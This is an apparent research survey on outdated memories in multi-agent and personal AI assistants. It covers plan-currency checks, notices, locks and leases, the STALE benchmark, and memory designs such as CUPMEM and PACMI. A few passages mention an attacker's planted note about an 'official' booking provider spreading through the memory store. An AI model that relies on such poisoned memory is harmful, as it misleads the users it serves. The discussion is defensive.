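The agent's memory is fresh if the version it holds (C) matches the latest version (H). Its plan is up to date if the version it was based on (F) matches H, a property called derivation currency. In the shipping example, C and H are both the cancellation, but F is still the original order. Rereading the order updates C but not F, so it can't reveal that the plan is out of date.

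In 30 trial runs without any checks, 28 of the plans were based on the old version of the requirement, although only three of the acting agents had an old copy of it. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement and still took the wrong action.

To detect an outdated plan from another session, the software needs a record of which versions went into the plan. Chen and colleagues tested the checking program from S-Bus, a program that normally relies on a log of what the current session has read. It detected none of 30 outdated plans from another session, but detected all 30 when they supplied the versions that the plan's author had used.

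PlanFence stores links from each plan to its inputs. Before an important action, it follows the links, requests the newest version of each input, and allows one new plan if any input has changed. It completed all 30 live tasks correctly. A system that only refreshed its memory, after the agent had chosen an action, failed all 30.

Refreshing before the agent chose an action did better at first, with 28 of 30 agents taking the right action. But none of those tasks ended correctly, because another agent that audited the result still had the old requirement and undid the work. So a correction also has to reach any other agent that can change the outcome.

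PlanFence depends on the application to record the links and checks only the inputs the application declares. In Alice's case, the assistant would have had to record, when it wrote the to-do list, that the parking item came from the cycling memory. An input can also change between the check and the action.

### What each remedy costs

Lyu and colleagues compared several ways of coordinating agents on ten pairs of tasks, chosen because the tasks in each pair interfere with each other. In one pair, an agent repairs services that are running a faulty version of some software while a second agent sets up a trial copy of one of those services. Without coordination, the first agent made its list of services, and then the second copied the faulty version just before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the copy remained faulty because it wasn't on the first agent's list.

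Running the two agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds and gave the right result. Locks, which make one agent wait while another uses the same data, took 53.1 seconds. A version check at commit took 63.7 seconds, because the second agent discovered the conflict only at the end and had to start over. CoAgent notified the second agent when the repair happened. That agent changed one setting and finished correctly, for a total of 32.8 seconds.

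Across all ten pairs, uncoordinated agents got 13% of trials right. CoAgent's accuracy was within about 5% of that achieved by running the agents one after another, and it was 1.4 times as fast. It fell short because in five of 100 trials the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The tests used an inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better.

CoAgent's rules might not have helped Alice, though. The system puts the agents in a fixed order when they start and sends notices only from earlier agents to later ones, which prevents two agents from endlessly redoing their work in response to each other. But if session A comes before session B, A won't receive B's correction. This is correct under CoAgent's rules, because the outcome is the same as if A had finished before B began. That standard is reasonable for two agents doing separate jobs, but a user's correction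 should take priority over every running session.

The table applies each remedy to Alice's morning. Speeds and token counts from Lyu and colleagues are relative to running the agents in turn.

| Remedy | What happens to session A | Measured cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread before each action | It finds the new note before paying | 152 ms per action (Chen and colleagues) | It follows a plan made from the old note |
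| Push a notice | It learns of the change soon after 9:05 | 1.15 times the tokens (Lyu and colleagues) | The model ignores or misjudges the notice |
| Check versions at commit | The software blocks the payment and A starts over | 0.93 times the speed, 1.83 times the tokens (Lyu and colleagues) | Earlier actions may be impossible to undo |
| Lock the note | B's correction waits until A finishes | 1.04 times the speed (Lyu and colleagues) | Alice can't correct her own memory |
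| Lease the note | It has to reread once the lease runs out | No test on live agents | It uses the old note until then |

Version checks can add less overhead than the table shows. Khan found that they increased token use by about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others, while locks used up to 2.3 times as many tokens as no protection. The results probably differ because a failed check in Lyu and colleagues' tests discarded a whole task, whereas Khan's checks covered shorter steps. Checking just before each important action should therefore add less overhead than checking once at the end.

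Whether to push notices or check before an action depends on how often memories change. Chen and colleagues measured both over simulated mobile networks. Pushing every change to every agent took 52 milliseconds per action when there was one change for every four actions, but 1,196 milliseconds when there were 16 changes for every action. PlanFence's checks took between 143 and 237 milliseconds across that range. Pushing was faster or about as fast up to roughly one change per action. A personal assistant is well below that rate, since facts like how someone gets to work rarely change, while a team of agents editing a shared plan could easily be above it.

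A notice should be short. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, calculates that sending an 8,192-token document to five agents at each of 50 steps takes about two million tokens, even if the document hardly changes. Parakhin instead adapts a method from computer processors, which marks each agent's copy as invalid when the document changes and sends the new text only when an agent needs it. In simulations, this saved between 84% and 95% of the tokens. But unlike a processor, a model can still use an invalid copy, because the old text remains in its context. Liu and colleagues' results with alerts suggest that it often will.

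A lease is time-limited permission to rely on a copy. If session A's lease began at 9:00, a five-minute lease would make it reread the note before paying at 9:10, but a 15-minute lease would let it pay for the parking without rereading. Traditional leases also make the store hold back changes until the lease ends, which is a drawback here because Alice would have to wait until 9:15 to correct a fact about herself. Parakhin's design is the closest one here. It limits how many steps an agent can take with an old copy, and he tested it only in simulation.

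Leases are simple and could add little overhead. Rereading a 500-token memory every five minutes would add 12,000 tokens to a two-hour session, and far fewer if the software first checked whether anything had changed. Leases suit background facts, where a few minutes' delay does little harm. Before a payment or a deletion, the software should check the current version even if the lease has not expired.

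### A consistent store can still hold a false statement

All of these methods deliver what is in the store, whether or not it is true. The note about the "official" booking provider would pass every version check, since it is the newest and no other note contradicts it. A service that shows new notes to every agent within a second would spread the attacker's claim just as fast. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states, "A memory write is not a belief commit." Storing a claim and deciding that agents may rely on it should be separate steps.

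An agent can also make mistakes even when its information is current. In one of Chen and colleagues' control tests, nothing changed after planning and every action passed the version check, but two of the 30 decisions were still wrong.

Alice's own store was consistent but wrong for weeks, because no newer version of the cycling note existed until she mentioned the train. Notices, locks and leases can only deliver corrections that have already been made, so until then the assistant could have caught the error only by noticing that the note no longer fitted other things she had said, such as her new address.

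## Do models notice when a stored memory no longer holds?

Models usually notice a direct correction if they can read it. They often miss a new fact that undermines an old one without mentioning it. Even when they do notice, they may still act on the old memory.

Suppose that in September Alice gives the assistant a new delivery address, 40 kilometres from her office. The address contradicts her profile summary, which says she lives close to the office, and makes it unlikely that she still cycles to work. She hasn't mentioned her commute, so the assistant has to infer that it has probably changed.

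*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines an implicit conflict as one where a new message is incompatible with an earlier belief, given ordinary knowledge of the world, but nobody has said that the belief is out of date. "I no longer cycle to work" would instead be an explicit correction.

In their main example, a user asks for cycling gear because they enjoy riding to work every day. Months later, the user asks how to recover from breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change how the assistant plans the user's next commute.

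They divide implicit conflicts into two types:

- Type I: both messages are about the same attribute. A user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- Type II: a change in one attribute invalidates another. The broken leg changes the user's health, which changes how they can get to work.

Alice's new address conflicts with the profile summary about where she lives (Type I) and with the note about how she travels (Type II).

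Explicit corrections are much easier. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) gave frontier models artificial histories with plainly worded updates, such as "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now", and they answered every question correctly. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a layer of checks for outdated memories. The checks brought no consistent benefit when updates were explicit, but on Type II conflicts they raised accuracy by 18.5 to 27.5 points over the best of the simpler methods.

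### What STALE tested

STALE is a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of each type. One language model wrote the old message, and another wrote a later message that implicitly undermined it. The researchers reviewed and edited the results. They then turned both messages into short chats and placed them among unrelated ones, so each scenario has 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens.

Each scenario has three questions, or 1,200 in all, and the researchers asked each one separately. For the cyclist, the questions would be:

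- Recognising the change: "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
- Resisting a false premise: "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
- Acting on the new state: "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

A response passes the second question only if it challenges the premise or acknowledges the injury. It passes the third only if its plan suits someone with a broken leg, and a vague answer fails.

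The table gives the percentage of questions each system passed, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. The last three rows are memory systems that used GPT-4o-mini as their model.

| System | Recognised the change | Resisted the false premise | Acted on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
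| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model tested, at 55.2% overall. On Type I conflicts, it recognised 92% of the changes when asked about them directly, but when the question contained a false premise, it resisted that premise in only 30% of cases. The history was the same both times, so the difference came from the question.

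A few of these failures are debatable. A bicycle still needs maintenance when its owner can't ride it, so a maintenance plan isn't clearly wrong. But other questions leave less doubt, such as a request for a scenic cycling route to work the next day.

An agent can get a false premise from another agent or an old to-do list, as well as from a user, who might seem unlikely to forget their own broken leg and ask such a question. A learned procedure that begins "Because Alice cycles to work, check the forecast at seven" supplies the same kind of premise every morning.

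The Zep result also shows the limits of a well-designed store. Zep can put an end date on a fact only after a model detects that the fact is no longer true.

### Retrieving a newer fact and using it

LightMem, a research memory system, did best of the five that Chao and colleagues tested, so they examined where it went wrong. For each question, they checked whether the 20 memories it retrieved included the new evidence.

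| | Recognising the change | Resisting the false premise | Acting on the new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the new evidence | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Ranked the old evidence first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| Failed despite retrieving the new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

LightMem usually found the newer fact, but its answers often didn't reflect it. When the question contained a false premise, 99.0% of answers failed even though the new evidence was in the prompt.

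The problem began when LightMem built its memory. When new evidence arrived, the system retrieved the three most similar entries. In 60.5% of cases, these included the old memory that the new evidence undermined. LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those old memories for an update and usually kept both the old and new entries.

In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the system correctly answered that they had moved. But when a question assumed the user was still in Seattle and asked for neighbourhood resources, the Seattle memory ranked first and the best Austin memory tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle.

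Retrieving a newer fact puts it in the prompt but doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. The answer depends on the fact if changing the fact would change what the answer recommends. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) uses a similar test to define when a response depends on something about the user, whether or not the response mentions it.

This definition helps explain why it is hard to catch outdated assumptions by checking an answer's claims. The advice "Leave at 8:15" may assume a short bicycle ride without mentioning a bicycle. Sun and He asked GPT-5.5 to list the outdated assumptions in a set of draft answers. The model found the relevant one in every answer to a false-premise question, but in only 38% of answers to open-ended requests.

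The LightMem figures don't isolate the memory system's contribution, because they also depend on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024. The model also failed every false-premise question when it received both relevant chats directly. Still, it reached 68.0% overall with CUPMem, the same researchers' prototype, which decides which old memories still hold when new ones arrive.

Other tests have found a similar gap between having the right information and using it. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on simulated users whose circumstances changed. LangMem, a toolkit for adding memory to agents, was the most accurate of the six on questions about these changes. It retrieved the right memory among its top three results for 78.4% of these questions but answered only 49.7% correctly.

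A model can note that a memory is outdated and still act on it in the same response. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents that returned to a conversation after a break. In 116 of 346 cases where a scheduled date had passed, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still recommended the outdated plan in its final answer.

Reasoning before acting can help when the change is simple. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents by having them record whether a file was locked and then changing its lock status. When the agents reasoned at the moment of decision, they responded to changes that were missing from their saved notes.

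Chao and colleagues also looked for signs of where a model resolves the conflict internally. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in two Qwen models. The models gave little attention to the old chat while processing the new one, but gave clear attention to both while processing the question. When they answered correctly, they tended to give relatively more weight to the new chat. This suggests that these models weigh old and new evidence mainly when a question makes it relevant, although attention patterns don't prove what caused an answer.

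### Do newer models do better?

The best model in STALE, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%, but it dates from February 2026, so current models may score higher. Results for other models are hard to compare with this score because the researchers changed the set-up.

Sun and He ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5. It scored 39.5% overall and resisted the false premise in 21.5% of Type I cases and 12.5% of Type II cases. But the model received only excerpts of about 5,700 tokens instead of the full 150,000, and the excerpts contained both the old and new statements in only 58% of scenarios. The lower score therefore doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at this task.

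Adding an audit raised accuracy on STALE to 73.6%. The audit lists what has changed about the user, checks the draft answer against each change, and rewrites the answer if necessary. It also rewrote 80% of answers in a separate set of cases where nothing had changed, mostly by adding questions to the user. A version that could only make repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and scored 72.3% on STALE.

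Xiong and colleagues adapted the Type II scenarios into tasks where an agent returns to a team after an absence. Without TRACE's checks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46% on the original Type II questions. Gemini 3 Flash is the lighter Gemini model, so its higher score is more likely due to the set-up than to greater ability, because the returning agent is given a record that includes what changed while it was away.

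*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test, gave 25 frontier models 4,245 multiple-choice questions about simulated users. Each user has a six-month history in which life events change some of their preferences. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. The conversation about the event doesn't state the new preference.

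When a preference had changed, one of the five answers matched the old preference. All 25 models chose this answer more often than if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, probably in part because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

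Long histories don't fully explain these errors. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Part of that gain may have come from new information in the added sentence, since you can't tell how someone likes to receive advice just from knowing that they became a chief executive.

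Patel notes that OpenAI reported a 75.1% success rate for ChatGPT at updating outdated context in the company's own test, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI hasn't released the test, so outsiders can't tell how many of the changes in it were implicit.

### Was the newer fact missing or ignored?

Some researchers trace most errors to poor memory upkeep, while others emphasise what models do with the information they have. Patel supports the first view. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of 78 questions about changed facts when it could read the relevant conversations, but only 77% when it had to rely solely on its own notes, limited to 300 characters. The notes often no longer contained the updated fact. For example, when asked where someone called Rachel had moved, the model answered that it had no information about her.

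More space for notes didn't help in a smaller test of 25 questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48, and it stayed at 28% with 24 times as much space. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

GPT-5.4 scored 92% on Patel's questions but 15.7% on STALE. Patel's questions asked directly for the current value and came with only about two sessions of history, while STALE hid one implicit change among 50 sessions and included questions with false premises. A high score on ordinary update questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a case like Alice's new address.

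*MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure by asking four systems about facts that had changed across many revisions of Wikipedia articles. For about 42% of the questions, the retrieved passages or stored notes lacked the necessary evidence. For another 25%, the evidence was present but the answer was wrong. So even when the systems had the evidence, they answered incorrectly about 43% of the time.

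Two of their memory systems could add, edit or delete entries. About 77% of these systems' operations were additions, even though much of the material consisted of revisions. LightMem similarly keeps both the old and new facts. The newer fact is therefore often in the store, but the older one is too and may be used instead.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) suggests that memory systems could make better use of some of this stored information. Its benchmark has 234 scenarios and records whether each answer gives the current state, an outdated one, or something else. Adding one model call to work out the current state raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six existing memory and retrieval systems.

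The results are consistent if we treat memory as a series of steps. When a system keeps very short notes, the newer fact tends to be lost before anyone asks about it. Systems that keep longer notes are more likely to have the newer fact, but they then have to choose between it and the old one. Better search would help with missing facts but do little to help a system make that choice.

### How reliable are the scores?

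STALE used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade the answers. The model's grades matched human judgements on 95.8% of 240 responses. It rejected eight answers that people accepted and accepted two that people rejected, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

People can also disagree about what counts as a good answer. Sun and He had two people grade the same 100 cases, and the graders agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.126, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both graders still rated a later version of the audit above an earlier one, so the ranking of those two versions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

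The scenarios are synthetic, so they could be harder or easier than real conversations. For Type II conflicts, the researchers prompted the model to write like a mystery novelist planting clues in casual dialogue. They also removed other chats that might have hinted at the change. Real users tend to leave more clues. After moving, Alice might also mention a delayed train or ask about shops near her new home.

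On the other hand, each STALE history contains only one relevant change, while Alice's could contain dozens, some temporary or later reversed. The unrelated chats also come from another dataset rather than from the same invented user, so the important messages may stand out more than they would in a real history.

### Is the old memory false or only doubtful?

Under STALE's definition, the new message makes the old belief false, but some of its examples support a weaker conclusion. In one, a user has settled into life in Portland and later complains that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. STALE treats this as evidence that they no longer live in Portland. But they could be on holiday or visiting family, so an assistant that changed their home address would be overconfident.

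The broken leg raises a different problem because it will heal. It rules out cycling for some weeks, but "enjoys cycling to work" may still be true and could matter again in the spring. The researchers partly deal with this by dating each question to a time when the new fact still applies.

The grading rules also treat doubt inconsistently. A response to the recognition question passes if it says the old belief may no longer be valid, but a response to the open-ended request has to follow the new state, and the grader can fail it for being too general. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 92% to 71% on Type I conflicts could therefore come from reasonably cautious responses.

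Data from real people suggests that an assistant would often be wrong if it discarded old preferences after every life event. To calibrate HorizonBench, Li and colleagues asked 160 people to rate preferences that an upcoming event might affect, and to rate them again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of 470 events produced a large change in two to five of the six related preferences.

A later statement can also be false. Tao and colleagues included cases where someone contradicts a stable fact by mistake and the system should keep the original. LangMem, the best system at following real changes, answered only 19.4% of these questions correctly. The highest score on them was 43.8%, and no system recognised more than about 25% of the contradictions. Always trusting the newest statement would make this worse. It would also help whoever wrote the page about the "official" booking provider, since that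 claim could be newer than a correct one.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore recommends labelling old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or relevant only as history. Alice's new address doesn't settle which label the cycling note should have, because she might cycle to a station and take the train from there. Before paying for a month of bicycle parking, the assistant should ask her how she gets to work now.

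## How can an outdated memory be retired without being erased?

Software can retire an outdated memory by keeping its text and marking it so that it no longer guides current behaviour. Adding the mark is easy, but it is hard to find the memories that need one, because a stored memory stays the same when the facts it records change.

A memory system can limit how old a memory may get, check the memory against a source, or work out which old memories new evidence undermines. Only the age limit works without a signal from outside the system. Most recent research concerns new evidence, but only age limits and checks work when the user says nothing.

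### How long should a memory last?

The simplest model assumes that a fact changes at a constant rate r. A copy of age t is then stale with probability

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−rt).

Suppose people change how they get to work every 200 days on average, so r is 1/200 per day. If the assistant's developer accepts a 5% chance that the commute note is stale, the note should expire when 1 − exp(−t/200) reaches 0.05. That happens at t = −200 × ln(0.95), or about 10 days.

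The note expires after only ten days because a fact that lasts 200 days on average can still change soon after the system records it. The note is still 95% likely to be true when it expires, so deleting every memory at that point would discard 19 true ones for each stale one. Expiry therefore makes more sense as a prompt to check a memory than as a reason to delete it.

A single expiry time doesn't suit all facts. The table applies the same formula to three facts with invented rates of change.

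| Fact | Average time between changes | Expiry for a 5% limit | Chance of being stale after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task Alice is working on | 10 days | 12 hours | 63% |
| How she gets to work | 200 days | 10 days | 5% |
| Her employer | 10 years | 6 months | 0.3% |

Some systems lower confidence in every fact at the same rate. *Springdrift* (2026), a program for running agents, halves its confidence in a fact every 30 days by default. It calculates the lower confidence when it reads the fact and leaves the stored record unchanged. But if nobody mentions Alice's date of birth for a year, confidence in it falls to about 0.02% of its original level, even though a date of birth never changes.

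Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, gives the example of a melanoma patient whose record contains a genetic mutation from 2021, which is still present, and a scan finding from 2023, which later scans contradict. A uniform decay rate penalises the mutation more because it is older. In Karhade's tests, uniform decay did 18 times worse than ignoring age.

Karhade's alternative learns how long each type of fact stays valid from how often people record it and how much the value changes between records. A new blood pressure reading confirms the previous one if they match and retires it if they are very different. The tests used 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records, so they don't show how well this would work for someone's commute or preferences. A personal assistant would also have far fewer observations to learn from.

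In the same data, the constant rate seems to be only an approximation. In every group of Wikipedia facts and nine of the ten groups of medical facts, a value became less likely to change the longer it had lasted. Karhade models this with a Weibull distribution, in which P(stale) = 1 − exp(−(t/τ)^κ), where τ sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means the risk of change falls with age. If κ were 0.5 and the commute still lasted 200 days on average, the note would reach the 5% limit after about six hours instead of ten days. So new facts may need checking sooner than the constant-rate formula implies, and long-established ones less often.

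*Incident Memory* (2026), a system that stores lessons from operational incidents, sorts facts into four classes (structural, behavioural, contextual and ephemeral) and gives each class its own half-life. For each topic, it returns only the newest entry in each class. In tests with up to 5,000 entries, none of its results were stale, while systems that ignored time returned stale facts 20% to 40% of the time. Returning the newest entry helps only after someone has recorded the newer fact, so it would not have helped Alice in September, when the cycling note was the newest entry about her commute.

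Age limits are different from forgetting based on use. *FSFM*, a framework by Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), lowers a memory's score the longer the system goes without using or reinforcing it. That helps clear out greetings and other clutter, but recent use is little evidence that a memory is true. The assistant consults the cycling note every workday to send its rain warning, so the note would keep a high score even though it is wrong. A drug allergy that comes up once in three years would get a low score.

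### Checking a memory against a source

If an assistant held 300 facts about Alice and confirmed each one every 10 days, it would have to ask her 30 questions a day. It makes more sense to check a memory when an action depends on it. But agents may not choose the right memories to check.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two. One memory was a warning that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and shouldn't be repeated. In the key condition, a later record had withdrawn the warning, and an agent that looked up the warning's source would see that record too.

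Agents looked up the warning in only about 20% of runs, less often than if they had picked two memories at random. In 116 of the 150 runs where the warning was out of date, they made the decision it implied. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups on the warning, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the agents could usually use the newer record once they saw it.

A deployed agent wouldn't know which memory mattered, as the experimenter did. But adding one sentence that told agents to prefer checking memories that limited an action they were considering achieved nearly the same result, raising correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each memory had little effect on what agents checked. The instruction may work less well elsewhere, because in this test the outdated limit applied to the most tempting action.

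The source must also be one that could have changed. Rereading Alice's message from March would only confirm that she cycled then. The assistant can check a website for a price or an opening time, but the only current source for her commute may be Alice herself.

### Recording when a fact was true

When Alice finally mentions the train, the system has the evidence to retire the cycling note. Overwriting the note would lose its history, which a developer might need to find out why the assistant sent rain warnings in late September.

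Records like Zep's keep a fact's history because they track both when the fact was true in the world (valid time) and when it was in the store (transaction time). If Alice starts taking the train on 7 September and tells the assistant on 5 October, the fact's valid time starts on 7 September and its transaction time starts on 5 October.

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
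| Alice cycles to work | By 12 March | 7 September | 12 March | 5 October |
| Alice takes the train | 7 September | | 5 October | |

Asking how she travelled on 20 September now returns the train, while asking what the assistant believed that day returns cycling, which explains the rain warnings. *TOKI* (2026), a design for agent memory, handles both queries with a single operation that takes a date for each timeline. When two facts conflict, it makes one current and moves the other to a recoverable audit record.

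Zep fills in these dates with a language model. Rasmussen and colleagues explain that the model compares a new fact with related ones already in the graph. If it finds a contradiction between facts whose periods overlap, the system sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. The recorded end date therefore depends on what the user says. If Alice says only "I take the train now", the record may show that she cycled until 5 October.

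An end date is also the wrong correction for a memory that was never true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that two-time records can distinguish a superseded fact from one that was always false, but the software has to use them that way. Suppose Alice tells the assistant which booking provider her company really uses. Zep's usual rule would add an end date to the false "official provider" note, and the history would wrongly show that it had been correct until then. The system should withdraw the note and record no period when it was true.

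Some experimental evidence supports keeping old memories. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared several memory methods on questions about the present and the past. On questions about the past, a method that had a language model rewrite outdated memories in place was only 42% accurate, while several methods that kept the old text were 100% accurate.

#### Recognising two versions of the same fact

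To supersede a memory, a system has to recognise that an old and a new statement are about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which cycling team Peter Sagan rode for. When a store kept every version and searched by similarity, a stale version ranked first for 53% of the test questions. The old and new statements both name Sagan, so similarity gives little reason to prefer either one.

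Vector stores commonly treat two statements as versions of the same fact if their embeddings are close enough. When every statement used full names, overwriting older statements matched this way put the current value first for 86% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 51%. A method that also used a list of alternative names reached 78%, about five percentage points below one that was given the correct grouping of statements.

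Alice's remarks could be harder to match than these. For example, "I'm usually on the 7:42" supersedes the cycling note but shares no important words with it.

#### Keeping old versions out of the prompt

An outdated memory can still do harm if a search returns it alongside its replacement. Sorting the two most similar results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of Murshed's questions, but an old version was still among the top five results for nearly all of them. In another comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every question, but only one also returned old versions. When the prompt showed no dates, these old versions lowered answer accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another.

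*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect more directly. Two models received four numbered statements and were told that a higher number meant a newer fact. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer gave the outdated value.

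The models were small, and the test may exaggerate the effect. Its "current" facts were invented, so the outdated versions often matched what the models had learned in training. In one example, a statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* replaced an earlier one that correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. A model has no such prior knowledge of personal details like how Alice gets to work.

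Still, the cycling note adds little when Alice asks what time to leave. Searches should exclude superseded memories unless the question is about the past, and the search itself has to apply this rule. Murshed found that Graphiti, the engine inside Zep, marked old facts as invalid but that its default search ignored those marks.

### CUPMEM: judging old memories when new evidence arrives

End dates work well once a system knows that two facts conflict. Alice's new delivery address is a harder case because it doesn't mention her commute. CUPMEM, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside the STALE benchmark, looks for such conflicts as soon as new information arrives.

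CUPMEM sorts memories into ten areas of a person's life, such as health, work and transport. Each area contains slots for particular attributes. Some slots normally hold one current value, such as the user's main way of commuting, while others can hold several, such as hobbies. Alice's address would go through three steps:

1. **Search.** CUPMEM records the address under location and retrieves older memories from that area. A language model also predicts which other areas the change might affect, so the search extends to transport and finds the cycling note. A limited search of the remaining memories acts as a backup.
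2. **Judgement.** A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. "Alice lives close to her office" is stale. Her commute should probably be unknown.
3. **Answering.** When Alice asks a question, CUPMEM works out what the question assumes and checks it against these decisions. Active memories can support an answer, and stale ones serve only as history. If a value is unknown, the old one can't be used as the default.

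CUPMEM differs from ordinary memory systems mainly in when it chooses between old and new facts. LightMem leaves that choice to the model while it is answering, whereas CUPMEM makes it once, in advance, and every later answer must be consistent with it.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, and most of the gain came from questions that mentioned the old belief. With CUPMEM, the model recognised about 90% of the changes when asked about them and resisted a false premise about 77% of the time. Without CUPMEM, it never resisted a false premise.

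Acting on the new state remained much harder. When a user asked for help, such as a commute plan for the week, CUPMEM's answers fitted the new situation in 32% of cases where the old and new messages concerned the same attribute, and 43% where one change undermined another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% without a memory system. CUPMEM probably did worse because an open request contains no outdated assumption for it to block, so it has to identify on its own which facts matter to the plan, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak model for that.

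Another drawback of CUPMEM is its cost, about $0.37 per test scenario compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Its categories are also fixed in advance. The researchers designed them separately from the benchmark, but both cover everyday personal facts, so the score doesn't show how CUPMEM would handle a coding agent's notes about software versions and server settings.

### PACMI: following the consequences

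CUPMEM predicts which areas of life a change might affect. A system that has recorded which memories it used to write others can follow those links instead of predicting. PACMI does this and gives each memory one of four states.

Its main example concerns a hotel booking. An agent holds a memory about Hotel X, a claim based on that memory, and a decision based on the claim. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on 10 January. A language model compares this news with the stored memories and detects that it updates the memory about Hotel X. PACMI then follows the links from that memory and changes the state of each memory that depends on it.

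| State | Meaning | In the hotel example | Score adjustment for questions about the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Can support current answers | A similar memory that doesn't depend on the old one | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Rests on something that has changed | The claim | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Mainly useful for questions about the past | The decision | −0.10 |
| Superseded | A newer value has replaced it | The original memory about the hotel | −0.22 |

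The type of link determines the new state. A "supports" link marks the next memory as needing verification, while a "used by" link marks it as historical only. If two paths reach the same memory, it gets whichever state is lower in the table. PACMI never changes a memory's text, so the agent can still explain why it once chose Hotel X.

The unaffected memory closely resembles the outdated one, so a system that retired everything similar to the old fact would retire it too. PACMI leaves it active because no link connects the two memories.

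Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases. Each case had six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the present, one with an outdated premise and one about the past. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, while the best alternative, a system that links related notes, made 29. The whole difference came from the questions with an outdated premise.

Following the links may have contributed little to that result. When the researchers turned off this step, errors rose from 3 to 11, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check on each question's premise raised errors on the outdated-premise questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. That check compares the question with the superseded memories and, if it finds an outdated assumption, puts the old and current facts in the prompt.

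The links had little chance to affect the results, because each case had only six memories and the search returned five. The model nearly always received the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences without labels. In a store with thousands of memories, the search might return the claim about the hotel without the news that it had sold out. The label could then be the only warning, but the test doesn't show whether it would improve answers.

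PACMI also received the links ready-made from the case writers. Every case had the same chain of three memories, and both later memories were always affected. PACMI therefore couldn't lose points for retiring a dependent memory that was still valid, which could easily happen in Alice's store.

### Does anything else support the memory?

Because Alice cycled to work, the assistant stored a derived memory that she needs time to change clothes before her first meeting. If Alice has also mentioned that she goes running before work, this memory would still be correct after she switched to the train. A system that only followed the links from the cycling memory would retire it by mistake.

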